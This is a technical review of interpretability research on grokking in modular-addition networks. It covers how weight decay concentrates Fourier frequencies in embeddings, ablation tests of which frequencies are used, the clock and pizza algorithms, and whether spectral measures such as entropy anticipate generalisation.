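If a and b are equal, both grow at the rate g − λ, so they shrink exponentially to zero when g is less than λ. For a single matrix, the equation is da/dt = g − λa, and the strength settles at g/λ, which may be small but isn't zero. Weight decay on a product therefore removes weak directions, while on a single matrix it only shrinks them.

The effect is stronger when the chain has more matrices. For a product of L matrices, the minimum total squared norm of the matrices is L times the sum of σ^(2/L) over the product's singular values σ. With four matrices, each direction adds to this norm an amount proportional to the square root of its singular value.

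This argument is exact when the loss includes a penalty on squared norms. AdamW applies its decay separately from the rescaled gradient, and Truong and colleagues point out that the two methods are not equivalent for adaptive optimisers. The preference for low rank should broadly carry over to AdamW, but the exact threshold will not.

The gradient produces the waves in the embeddings; low rank alone would not. Weight decay limits how many directions the waves can occupy, which usually limits the number of frequencies too.

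### The maximum-margin solution uses every frequency

An influential theoretical result seems to conflict with the growth of only a few frequencies. In 2023, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues studied which network has the largest margin for a given size of weights. The margin is how far the right answer's score exceeds that of the highest-scoring wrong answer, on the sum where this difference is smallest. In Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's summary, each neuron in the largest-margin network uses a single frequency, and together the neurons use every frequency. The theorem applies to wide networks with one hidden layer, no bias terms and a squaring activation, when the training set contains all the sums.

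Spreading the output over every frequency helps because the waves then cancel at every wrong answer. Consider an idealised network whose scores are a sum of cosines with weights that add up to 1. The right answer scores 1. For p = 113, the wrong answers score −1/112 on average whatever the weights are, so the highest wrong score is at least −1/112. Equal weights on all 56 frequencies give every wrong answer exactly that score, so the right answer has the largest possible lead over the highest wrong score, about 1.01. With equal weights on the five key frequencies of the 2023 network, the lead is 0.48.

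He et al. found the same advantage in networks of 128 neurons with fixed weights for p = 23. The average loss fell from 1.64 with one frequency to 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four and below 10⁻¹⁴ with all 11.

The result depends on the theorem's measure of size, the L₂,₃ norm, which cubes the length of each neuron's list of weights, adds up the cubes, and takes the cube root. A squaring neuron's output is also proportional to the cube of this length, because it multiplies two input weights by one output weight. Doubling one neuron's output therefore increases the sum of cubes by the same amount as adding a second identical neuron.

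Ordinary weight decay instead penalises the squares of the weights. Doubling a neuron's output then multiplies its penalty by only 1.59, while adding a second identical neuron doubles the total penalty. This favours fewer, larger neurons, and possibly fewer frequencies.

A rough calculation shows that changing the measure can reverse the result. The table gives the relative penalty for achieving the same lead in the idealised network for p = 113, if each frequency has the same number of neurons.

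| Frequencies | Lead per unit of output | Relative cost, squared lengths | Relative cost, cubed lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0015 | 75 | 650 |
| 5 (2023 key frequencies) | 0.48 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 56 | 1.01 | 3.8 | 0.99 |

Using all 56 frequencies gives less than half the penalty of using five when the penalty is based on cubed lengths, but about 37% more when it is based on squared lengths. Using a single frequency gives a very high penalty in both cases. The calculation leaves out the error terms that real neurons produce, so the exact penalties are less reliable than the finding that the ranking changes.

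The architecture matters for the same reason. A ReLU neuron that receives its numbers directly, without a learned embedding, multiplies only one input weight and one output weight, so its output is proportional to its squared length. Squares then replace the cubes in the theorem, and ordinary weight decay should not favour few frequencies. A learned embedding adds a third factor, so the column for squared lengths applies. Attention and a separate unembedding matrix add more factors and should favour few frequencies more strongly.

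Results from trained networks are consistent with this pattern. The ReLU network of He and colleagues had no learned embedding and used every frequency, while the transformers of Nanda and colleagues and Rangamani's recurrent networks learned an embedding and used only a few. But He and colleagues also trained on every sum without weight decay, while Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the sums with strong weight decay. Either of these training differences could explain part of the contrast.

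The theorem also describes a best possible network, which training may not reach. A transformer that has settled on five frequencies would have to grow a sixth from almost nothing. If the sixth starts below the threshold set by weight decay, it will shrink again, even if a network with more frequencies would have a larger margin.

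## Testing whether a direction is really unused

The network may still use a direction that has shrunk almost to zero in the embedding, because later layers can amplify a small component or ignore a large one. Norms and singular values measure only a component's size, so it takes further tests to find out whether the network uses it.

### Size and use

The main 2023 network largely ignored one of the six strong frequencies in its embedding.

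The same network also appears to amplify its key frequencies after the embedding. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of a transformed vector for the first number, v(a), and one for the second, v(b). If the weight on the first number is A, the output is Av(a) + (1 − A)v(b). Nanda and colleagues found that two of the four heads, numbered 1 and 3, transform the numbers in almost the same way, and that their values of A add up to almost exactly 1 for every sum. Their combined output is therefore

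Av(a) + (1 − A)v(b) + (1 − A)v(a) + Av(b) = v(a) + v(b)

The attention weights cancel, and the two heads together add another copy of the key frequencies to the signal. Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that the network compensates by using two heads to enlarge it. If so, these frequencies reach the neurons more strongly than the embedding's norms indicate.

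A network can even shrink a direction without changing its answers at all. Suppose E contains two cosine waves of equal size, along orthogonal directions x and y of length 1, and the next matrix, W, turns x into g and y into h. The second line below makes the first wave ten times smaller in E and enlarges the matching part of W by the same factor:

E = 5c₁₄xᵀ + 5c₃₅yᵀ,  W = xgᵀ + yhᵀ

E′ = 0.5c₁₄xᵀ + 5c₃₅yᵀ,  W′ = 10xgᵀ + yhᵀ

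EW and E′W′ both equal 5c₁₄gᵀ + 5c₃₅hᵀ, so the later layers receive the same input. But the singular values of the embedding change from 5 and 5 to 5 and 0.5. The share of frequency 14 falls from 50% to 1%, below the random baseline of 1.8%.

Weight decay makes such an extreme case unlikely. If g and h have length 1, the squared entries of the two matrices add up to 52 in the first line and 126 in the second. Milder imbalances are harder to rule out, especially early in training.

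Single neurons allow the same exchange, as Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grokking Can Be Steered*. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the network's output unchanged. They therefore compared a size-based measure with a use-based one in networks trained on addition modulo 31. The computation was spread over the equivalent of 60% of the layer's neurons when measured by the size of the outgoing weights, but 42% when measured by how much removing each neuron changed the right answer's score. These figures rose to 99% and 80% with a training rule that gave every neuron a gradient of equal size. Both measures ranked the networks in the same order, but the size-based one overstated how widely each network spread its computation.

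### Following a frequency into the later layers

The simplest way to test whether a direction is used is to multiply E by the matrices that take it as input, then take the Fourier transform of the product. In the example above, EW and E′W′ have identical Fourier norms, so the rescaling doesn't affect the result.

In a one-layer transformer, each head uses the embedding E in two ways. Its value and output matrices determine what it passes on about each number, and their product with E, like E itself, has one row per number. Its key matrix, combined with the query from the "=" token, gives each number a single attention score, and the list of p scores has its own Fourier transform.

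Nanda and colleagues computed both for the main 2023 network:

| Head | Main frequency of the attention scores | Variance in the scores explained by that frequency | Frequencies passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 99.0% | Almost only 35 |
| 1 | 42 | 95.2% | All five key frequencies |
| 2 | 52 | 99.1% | Almost only 52 |
| 3 | 42 | 92.4% | All five key frequencies |

No head passes on a significant amount of the embedding's sixth frequency, so that frequency drops out at the first step after the embedding. A trace of it could remain in the attention scores of heads 1 and 3, where a single frequency leaves 5% to 8% of the variance unexplained.

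The next test uses the neuron-to-logit map at the output end of the network. This map is the product of the MLP's output matrix and the unembedding, with one row for each answer and one column for each neuron. Taking its Fourier transform over the answers gives two directions in neuron space for each frequency, one for the cosine and one for the sine. In the main 2023 network, the ten directions for the five key frequencies reproduce all of the map except a remainder with less than 0.55% of the map's norm.

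This map leaves out a second route to the output, a skip connection that carries the MLP's input past the neurons. Nanda and colleagues checked that they could ignore it. Setting the skip connection to zero raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ but left the accuracy unchanged.

The norms of the neuron-to-logit map also measure only size. A direction in the map affects the answers only if the neurons' outputs vary along it, so Nanda and colleagues projected the outputs onto each of the ten directions. A single wave in a + b accounted for 93.2% to 98.2% of the variance in each projection. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* uses the same test to confirm that its image generator represents the sum rather than some other periodic pattern.

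*Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model*, a set of informal notes on the 2023 work, explains that such a projection should give the same value for the inputs 8 and 0 as for 4 and 4, because the sums are equal. The notes add that this test shows that the sum is present by the end of the network, which the network's high accuracy already implied, but not how the earlier layers computed it.

### Removing a frequency or a singular direction

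A more direct test removes a component and measures the damage. Removing frequency k from the embedding, or removing the i-th singular direction, gives

E − cₖcₖᵀE − sₖsₖᵀE  or  E − σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

The rest of the network stays the same. Training and test loss should be measured separately, because a direction that stores memorised sums lowers only the training loss.

| Training loss | Test loss | Likely role of the component |
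|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Unused, or other components can replace it |
| Rises | Unchanged or falls | Stores memorised training sums |
| Rises | Rises | Part of the general method |

Accuracy is a poor substitute for loss in this test. Rangamani removed frequencies from the unembedding of the recurrent network for p = 113, which had six. Removing any one of them left the accuracy at 99.4% or higher, so each frequency looked dispensable on its own. Removing them one after another gave a different result:

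| Frequencies removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 87.3% |
| 4 | 28.3% |
| 5 | 6.2% |
| 6 | 0.9% (chance) |

Even one remaining frequency gives the right answer the highest score, but each removal shrinks its lead over the other answers until noise in the network puts a wrong answer ahead. The loss rises before accuracy falls because it depends on the size of that lead. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one key frequency from the output scores of the main 2023 network, the loss increased significantly.

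Removing singular directions from an embedding can also damage more than one frequency. When Rangamani removed all the embedding's components related to one frequency, others weakened too, because the singular directions in that embedding mix frequencies. Removing a frequency with the Fourier formula leaves every other frequency within E unchanged.

A removal test needs a control, because removing almost anything from a network can do some harm. Sager and colleagues removed frequencies from the first layer of networks for p = 31, where there are only 15 frequencies. They compared removing the strongest frequencies, ranked by squared size in the weights, with removing frequencies chosen at random. The table gives the average test accuracy of five networks trained with standard backpropagation.

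| Frequencies removed | Strongest | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 94% |
| 4 | 44% | 83% |
| 6 | 19% | 62% |
| 8 | 6% | 44% |

In every network, removing the strongest frequencies did more damage than removing the same number of random ones, for every number from 2 to 14. A frequency's strength was therefore a good guide, on average, to how much the network used it, though it can mislead about a particular frequency.

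The result also depends on what replaces the removed component. Setting an activation to zero removes its average as well as its variation, and later layers may rely on the average as a fixed offset. Sager and colleagues found 20 to 50 neurons in some networks that were active for every input and added the same amount to every answer's score. Setting these neurons to zero changed the scores substantially, but replacing each one with its average output changed test accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points.

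The skip connection around the 2023 network's attention layer is an even clearer case, because it carries only the vector of the "=" token, which is the same for every sum. Setting this vector to zero raised the loss to 19.1, far worse than guessing. Replacing it with its average would change nothing, because it never varies. The later layers depend on the vector even though it contains no information about the numbers.

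The two formulas for E avoid this problem if we centre E first and add the mean row back afterwards. Every wave averages zero over the p numbers, and once E is centred, so does every singular direction with a nonzero singular value.

### Restricted loss and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues turned removal tests into two progress measures that can be computed throughout training. Both act on the logits, the network's output scores, rather than the embedding.

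For each candidate answer, the logits for all pairs of inputs (a, b) form a 113 × 113 table. A two-dimensional Fourier transform expresses this table as a sum of 12,769 terms, each the product of one basis vector in a and one in b. At each frequency w, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) are built from four of these terms: cos(wa)cos(wb), sin(wa)sin(wb), sin(wa)cos(wb) and cos(wa)sin(wb). The five key frequencies therefore account for 20 terms.

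- **Restricted loss** is the loss after setting every term to zero except the constant term and these 20.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training sums after removing only the key frequencies and keeping everything else.

Restricted loss measures how well the trigonometric method would work on its own, and excluded loss measures how well the network would fit its training sums without that method. A memorised solution should be spread over many frequencies, so removing a few should hardly affect it. A rising excluded loss therefore indicates that the network increasingly depends on the key frequencies, even for sums it has already memorised.

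These measures take more computation than the spectra of the embedding, because the Fourier transform requires the logits for all 12,769 sums, including the held-out ones, at every checkpoint. Nanda and colleagues mention a version of the excluded loss that doesn't require knowing the key frequencies of the finished network. It computes the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies in turn and takes the highest value.

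Because the measures act on the logits, they can't show where a frequency came from. A high excluded loss at frequency 42 means that the answers depend on a wave of that frequency in the logits. Showing that this wave comes from the embedding's own component at frequency 42 requires removing that component from E.

At the end of training, the removals gave similar results in all four of the additional networks that Nanda and colleagues trained from different seeds:

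| Network | Test loss | Key frequencies removed | All other frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 2.07 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Seed 2 | 2.10 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Seed 3 | 2.05 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Seed 4 | 2.33 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.8 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

Removing the key frequencies raised every network's loss above that of a uniform guess, which is about 4.7. The remaining scores must therefore favour wrong answers with some confidence. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70% to 74%.

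That improvement is tiny in absolute terms, since the network already gave the right answer a probability of about 0.9999998. More importantly, removing over 90% of the frequencies did no harm, so nothing outside the key frequencies was helping the finished networks answer held-out sums.

A similar test one step earlier in the main network gave a consistent result. Restricting the neurons' outputs to the ten directions for the key frequencies halved the loss, to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Keeping only the other 502 directions raised the loss to 5.27.

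### Decomposing a whole training run

The SVD can also decompose an entire training run instead of a single embedding. Each row of the matrix holds all the network's weights at one checkpoint, so the singular directions are patterns of change across the whole network.

In an informal analysis of the main 2023 run, only five singular values of this 400-by-226,825 matrix were large. The first component was dense in the Fourier basis (spread over many frequencies), while the other four were sparse. Subtracting the first component from the network improved its generalisation, which suggests that this component held much of the memorised solution.

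In this case, the network did better without the component that ranked first by singular value. Only the component's Fourier spectrum and the removal test showed what it did. The evidence is limited to one run, with no published figures for the improvement. The other four components were also hard to interpret, even though the network's method was already known.

### The clock and pizza algorithms

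A circle in a network's embedding does not determine what the later layers compute, even when the network clearly uses it. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two one-layer transformers for p = 59, one with ordinary attention and one that always gave both numbers the same weight. Both embeddings were almost perfectly circular, with the waves accounting for about 99.8% of their first four principal components.

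Zhong and colleagues call the 2023 network's method, which adds angles by multiplying waves, the clock algorithm. The network with constant attention instead used what they call the pizza algorithm, which starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. With w = 2πk/p, the midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the sum can be read from the line's direction. The lines divide the disc into slices like those of a pizza. Finding the right slice takes only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily, and gives the answer c a score of about

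|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the clock algorithm's score. The first factor weakens the score when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre but have different sums, so a single circle isn't enough to distinguish the pairs.

Two measures that require running the network distinguished the pizza algorithm from the clock algorithm. Distance irrelevance is low when the right answer's score depends on the difference between the two numbers. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the other. Gradient symmetricity compares how a score responds to small changes in the two embeddings. It was 99% for the constant-attention network and 33% for the other. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle of the constant-attention network, the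 pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula explained about 75%.

The same network also had circles that were easy to see in the embedding but contributed little to its answers. Each of its three main circles had a companion at twice the frequency. The network answered 99.7% of sums correctly using only the main circles, and 16.7% using only the companions. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the companions play no significant role in the final predictions.

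Calling the companions "unused" would be too strong, though. Chance accuracy is 1.7% for p = 59, and accuracy with all six circles was 100%. Zhong and colleagues also report 91.4% for a network that keeps only the first six principal components, which they describe as three circles. If these are the same three circles, the companions matter more than the 99.7% figure suggests.

The companions also show why frequencies in the embedding and the output may not match. At frequency 2k, the midpoint is

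cos(w(a − b)) × (cos(w(a + b)), sin(w(a + b)))

Adding the embeddings of inputs a and b at frequency 2k produces a wave of frequency k in a + b, so a companion circle at frequency 2k in the embedding supports answers at frequency k. Comparing the embedding's frequencies with those of the neuron-to-logit map would wrongly mark this circle as unused. A frequency that appears only in the embedding should be compared with twice each key frequency, modulo p, before being dismissed.

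Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% validation accuracy had circular embeddings by the paper's definition. But this may be an underestimate, because the definition requires each of the first four principal components to be almost a single wave. One component can mix waves from circles of similar size, so an embedding made of perfect circles could fail the test.

Later papers dispute how different the two algorithms are. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined the inputs to the neurons in hundreds of trained networks. With either type of attention, the inputs to neurons of the same frequency formed a disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts. This was true even of a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the clock algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock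 algorithm is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* likewise treats the two as versions of one method, in which each neuron responds to a group of neighbouring numbers on its frequency's circle.

Sager and colleagues seem to report the opposite. In their networks, distance irrelevance was at least 0.97, and they found no sign of the pizza algorithm. The architectures can explain why the results differ. Sager and colleagues' networks receive the two numbers through separate sets of weights, whereas the discs appeared in networks that add or average the two embeddings. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained networks that keep the two embeddings separate, and these showed no disc and little dependence on the difference between the numbers.

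The main 2023 network may combine both algorithms. Heads 1 and 3 pass on v(a) + v(b), the kind of sum the pizza algorithm starts from, while heads 0 and 2 multiply waves, as the clock algorithm requires. If the network's scores followed the pizza formula exactly, clock waves could explain at most about 81% of their variance, but clock waves explain 95%. The final scores are therefore closer to the clock algorithm's, even if the network uses steps from both.

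## Whether spectral measures anticipate generalisation

A removal test shows whether a network uses a frequency at one checkpoint. A progress measure must also change before test performance does and have a causal connection with the later improvement. Several spectral measures do change before test performance, but the evidence for a causal connection is much weaker.

### Which measures move before test performance

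In the main 2023 run, the Gini coefficients of the embedding and the neuron-to-logit map rose sharply only during cleanup, so they accompanied generalisation instead of preceding it.

The two measures based on the logits changed much earlier. Excluded loss, the training loss without the key frequencies, started to rise at about epoch 1,400 and levelled off during cleanup. Restricted loss, which keeps only the key frequencies, began to fall during circuit formation, while test loss was still flat. Nanda and colleagues also plotted the network's accuracy with only the key frequencies, which improved before ordinary accuracy did. The network could already add numbers it had not seen together, but the memorised part of its logits still outweighed the part that gave the right answers.

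Frequency 34 in 575-lab's p = 113 run was growing long before test accuracy rose, so the flat Gini coefficient doesn't mean that the waves appeared late. Manning-Coe and colleagues found an early change in fully connected networks too. The inverse participation ratio, averaged over the neurons, rose throughout the plateau, although accuracy and loss did not improve. It kept rising well after both had levelled off.

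For singular values, the timing depends on the architecture. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong trained three types of network for p = 59 and measured how much of the total fall in the embedding's effective rank happened before test accuracy reached 90%.

| Network | Share of the fall completed at grokking |
|---|---|
| Transformer without LayerNorm | 87% |
| MLP | 66% |
| Transformer with LayerNorm | 25% |

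The two transformers differ only in LayerNorm, which rescales each vector of activations to a standard size. The 2023 network has no LayerNorm, so most of its compression should also come before generalisation. In the 575-lab run, an estimated two thirds or more of the fall in the participation ratio came before the transition, which fits this prediction. Truong's comparison used few seeds, so the order of the three networks is more reliable than the percentages.

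Measures of periodic structure can change before a model generalises, while measures of compression can change afterwards. Truong reports that Sivasankar's score for how widely hidden units share a frequency reached its final level 500 to 3,000 steps before grokking on modular addition. In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, the loops tracked in the embedding changed about 1,000 steps after test accuracy did.

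### The hindsight problem

Nanda and colleagues identified the key frequencies from the finished network and then computed excluded and restricted loss for earlier checkpoints. Someone watching the run at epoch 2,000 would not have known to track frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Choosing the frequencies afterwards also hides false alarms. In the 575-lab run, frequencies 6 and 25 grew and then almost vanished, so a plot of the four final frequencies would leave them out. A forecast must account for such frequencies, and for networks whose frequencies grow but which never generalise.

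The version of excluded loss that takes the highest value over all 56 frequencies can be computed without knowing which frequencies the network will eventually keep. Nanda and colleagues report that its curves are broadly similar to the originals, but they omit the plots. The highest value probably understates how much the network relies on waves, because removing one of five frequencies leaves the other four in place. Even in a network that has only memorised, it will usually be slightly above the ordinary loss, because it reflects the most harmful of 56 removals.

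The largest frequency share in the embedding at each checkpoint is a similar measure that takes almost no compute. In the 575-lab run, it would have picked out frequency 34 by epoch 1,000 without reference to the final network. It would not have shown that three more frequencies would join frequency 34, or when the network would generalise.

Nanda and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their own measures. They have no general way to tell how much a measure must change before test performance changes, so they could not have predicted when grokking would happen. Their five runs finished memorising at about the same time, but circuit formation and cleanup happened at different times in each.

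### Spectral entropy as a forecast

Truong and colleagues propose a way to predict that date in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*. They measure the activations in the last layer before the output rather than the embedding:

1. Run the network on a fixed set of 512 training sums and record the vector of d activations for each.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of these vectors and divide each eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues, which gives the shares q₁ to q_d.
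3. Compute the normalised spectral entropy, H = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ / ln d.

H is 1 when the activations vary equally in every direction and 0 when they vary along a single line. In general, H corresponds to equal variation along dᴴ directions.

Their main experiment used a one-layer transformer with d = 128, trained on 20% of the sums for p = 97. Across ten runs, H started at about 0.78 and had fallen to an average of 0.609 when test accuracy reached 99%, which took 14,360 steps on average. This drop is equivalent to going from about 44 equally strong directions to about 19.

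#### The threshold

Truong and colleagues call 0.609 a critical threshold and state that H fell below it before generalisation in every run, by 1,020 steps on average. But 0.609 is the average value of H at grokking, and individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. If H falls steadily, as they report, a run that grokked at 0.654 had not yet reached the threshold. In three of a further five runs, H was also above 0.609 at grokking.

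The 1,020-step figure comes from a different event, the first time H dropped by more than 0.05 within a window of about 1,000 steps. The end point is also late, because a network passes 99% accuracy near the end of its improvement. Test accuracy may therefore have already been rising when H dropped sharply.

#### The prediction error

The forecast itself is a formula for the number of steps left before grokking:

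steps left = 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65

At the starting value of 0.78, the formula gives about 13,300 steps, close to the length of an average run. At 0.65 it gives about 1,300.

Truong and colleagues report an average error of 4.1% for predictions made just before grokking. That is about 590 steps in an average run, whereas predicting at that point that grokking will happen at the next step would have almost no error. For predictions over the whole run, they give a 95% interval of about ±6,000 steps. They also report 12,370 steps of advance warning, but they count from when a run's forecast first comes within 20% of the correct step, and nobody can identify that moment until the network has grokked.

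Entropy still helps predict grokking. In a comparison of seven predictors, the distance of the entropy H from the threshold explained 51% of the variance in the time remaining before grokking, while the size of the weights explained 7%. The comparison left out the number of steps already taken, an obvious alternative. But a straight-line fit to elapsed steps would explain only about 12% of the variance in the grokking times of the five further runs, so entropy is probably the better predictor.

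#### Fourier alignment

To find out what the fall in entropy represents, Truong and colleagues measured how closely the activations follow waves. They correlated each of the activations' top ten principal components with the cosine and sine of a + b at all 48 frequencies. The Fourier alignment is the average of each component's highest absolute correlation.

Alignment started at 0.115, about what chance would produce with 96 waves and 512 sums. It rose to about 0.25 in the first 200 steps, while the network was memorising and entropy was still high, and averaged 0.62 at grokking. Even a network with perfect waves would usually score below 1, because the comparison waves have fixed starting points. A pure wave that starts at a random point scores about 0.90 on average and can score as low as 0.71.

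Before grokking, entropy and alignment had an average correlation of −0.82. Truong and colleagues conclude that entropy tracks the formation of Fourier structure. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because any two quantities that move steadily in opposite directions will have a strong negative correlation. Neighbouring checkpoints also resemble each other, so they aren't independent observations.

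Their experiment with an MLP for p = 41 is more informative. Its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the threshold, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. The highest correlation with any wave was 0.052. Concentrating the activations into a few directions was therefore not enough to make the model generalise. Truong and colleagues suggest that MLPs lack the transformer's tendency to learn waves, but the MLPs of Manir and Rupa did grok, so the architecture alone can't explain the failure.

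#### The mixing experiment

Truong and colleagues also tried to prevent the fall in entropy. At every training step, they replaced each activation vector with a mixture of 90% of itself and 10% of the vector for another sum. All ten networks still grokked, but not until step 19,420 on average. In a second version, they also rescaled the weights to match the size of those in the unmixed runs. Of 30 networks, 28 grokked, at step 22,664 on average. They conclude that entropy, rather than the size of the weights, is the main cause of the delay.

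However, the mixing intervention can raise entropy only by changing what the network learns. When the pairs are random, mixing multiplies the whole covariance matrix by 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which shrinks every eigenvalue by the same factor and leaves their shares and the entropy unchanged. Mixing also adds interference from an unrelated sum to every training example, which could delay grokking by itself. Truong and colleagues acknowledge possible side effects on the gradients and do not claim to have shown causation in the strict sense.

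### Experiments that change the spectrum

Removing the key frequencies from the logits shows that a network's current answers depend on them. But testing whether a more concentrated spectrum makes a network generalise sooner requires changing the spectrum during training.

#### A penalty on Fourier coefficients

In *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*, Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani add an ℓ₁ penalty, proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the Fourier coefficients of the embedding and unembedding. They report that it bypasses grokking and makes training up to three times faster.

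An ordinary squared penalty pulls less on a coefficient as the coefficient shrinks, while an ℓ₁ penalty keeps a constant pull and so can hold weak coefficients at zero. Because the ℓ₁ penalty acts on the same coefficients that Fourier norms summarise, the result supports a causal link between a sparse Fourier spectrum and early generalisation.

The penalty supplies a basis that suits the task, which the model would otherwise have to learn, so faster training with the penalty doesn't show that sparsity triggers generalisation in ordinary training. The penalty also shrinks the weights overall, which can affect grokking by itself. A good control would apply the same penalty after putting the numbers in a random order. If training were still faster, the Fourier basis would not be the reason.

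#### Training a matrix in decomposed form

In *Decomposed Learning*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams replace each weight matrix W with the product UΣVᵀ from its singular value decomposition and train the three factors. This greatly reduced the grokking delay on modular addition and in some cases eliminated it.

The product can start out equal to the original matrix, so the change need not alter the initial spectrum, but it does alter how each training step affects the singular values. Weight decay tends to remove weak directions from a product of matrices, which may be one reason for the faster generalisation. But training several factors also changes the size and direction of the gradient steps. The experiment shows that the delay depends on how the weights are represented, but it doesn't show that a particular set of singular values causes generalisation.

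If U and V do not stay orthogonal while such a network trains, the entries of Σ are no longer the singular values of W. Anyone measuring those values then has to multiply out the product and decompose it again at each checkpoint.

#### Equal singular values in the gradient

In *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2026) make all the singular values of each layer's gradient matrix equal while keeping its singular directions. On addition modulo 79, 97 and 127, networks trained this way generalised after a few epochs, whereas those trained with ordinary gradient descent went through a long plateau.

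They explain the plateau with a simple linear model that has two input features, one with a variance of about 1 and the other with a small variance ε. With a learning rate η, ordinary gradient descent multiplies the error along the weak feature by 1 − ηε at each step. The model quickly fits the training data using the strong feature, but its test accuracy stays poor until it also learns the weak one. Equalising the gradient changes the factor to 1 − η. If η = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, removing 90% of the error takes about 23,000 steps with ordinary gradient descent and 22 with the equalised gradient.

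The linear model is much simpler than a network that adds numbers, but Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob also show that the gradient of a two-layer network for p = 97 has very unequal singular values throughout training. Their results support the idea that slow directions cause the delay.

They do not show that the embedding has to become concentrated. Equal updates in every direction might even leave it with a broader spectrum, just as equal gradients for every neuron spread the computation over more neurons in Sager and colleagues' experiments. If a network trained with equalised gradients generalised immediately while its embedding still had a high effective rank, then generalisation would not require low rank. The embedding's Fourier norms might still be concentrated in a few frequencies, so it would be worth measuring both the singular values and the Fourier norms in such a run.

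### Values read at the moment of grokking

It is tempting to measure an embedding at the step where test accuracy rises and treat the result as a property of the general solution. Truong tested this practice by training MLPs for p = 59 for up to 200,000 steps. Each run kept the total size of the weights at a fixed multiple of the size at which an unconstrained network groks. Two neighbouring settings for modular addition gave these results:

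| Relative size of the weights | Effective rank at grokking | Effective rank after long training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 46 | 42 |
| 1.05 | 48 | 12 |

The two networks looked almost the same at grokking, but only the second later compressed its embedding. The first never fully generalised, and its accuracy levelled off near 99%. Across the settings where the embedding compressed, the effective rank at grokking was typically three to five times its final value. In transformers trained to convergence, the rank at grokking was 1.3 to 1.5 times the final value.

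On modular addition, the effective rank took a median of 18,000 steps after grokking to settle, about as long as the networks had taken to grok. Truong counts the rank as settled once it has completed 90% of its fall from its value at grokking. With stricter or looser criteria, the lag ranged from 0.65 to 1.46 times the grokking time.

Truong presents this lag as a correction to *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, which reported that networks find low-rank solutions at the same time as validation loss drops. The two findings can be reconciled, because a fall in rank that begins before grokking and ends long afterwards will appear to lead, coincide with or lag grokking, depending on whether a study dates the fall by its beginning, middle or end.

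Even a value measured late in training may not be final. In one MLP, the effective rank was about 22 at grokking and stayed there for a while, then fell to about 4 after the overall size of the weights roughly doubled. Truong's audit therefore checks that the network has fully generalised and that the measure has stopped changing, and flags runs that are too short to determine this.

Truong also reports a correction to an earlier result from the same project. For modular addition, the rank correlation between weight size and the time of compression was 0.95 on a small set of sizes, but it fell to 0.29 with nine sizes.

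A measure can be a useful early sign of grokking even if it hasn't converged by then. But it is misleading to compare values at grokking as if they described finished networks. The entropy threshold of 0.609 is a value at grokking, and in the runs it came from, entropy fell by another 0.039 on average afterwards.

### Networks that learn without a delay

If concentrated frequencies were specific to grokking, networks that generalise without a delay should lack them. Manning-Coe and colleagues tested this by scaling the initial weights of a network for p = 113 by different factors, keeping the training data, architecture and regularisation the same. Factors above about 0.4 produced grokking, which they define as a delay between fitting the training data and generalising that is longer than the fitting itself took. Smaller factors produced steady learning.

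Both kinds of network learned waves, and their neurons were concentrated on single frequencies to a similar degree. The final Fourier spectrum therefore describes the solution but does not show whether the network found it after a delay.

The networks differed more in how many weights they needed. Manning-Coe and colleagues measured compressibility by setting more and more of the smallest weights to zero and recording the accuracy. Some steadily trained networks were up to five times as compressible as the grokked ones. In the most compressible, removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy by only 5%.

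The mean inverse participation ratio in this most compressible group was almost ten times lower, which Manning-Coe and colleagues interpret as the Fourier representation breaking down. If they are right, a network can generalise well without neurons that are strongly concentrated on single frequencies. But the mean counts every neuron equally, so neurons with negligible weights could also have lowered it. Weighting each neuron by its effect on the output would help distinguish the two explanations.

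Compressibility peaked shortly after the plateau ended, at 67% above its final level in the grokking runs, then declined while the Fourier measure, the inverse participation ratio, kept rising. Fewer large weights and more concentrated frequencies are therefore separate developments, even in the same network.

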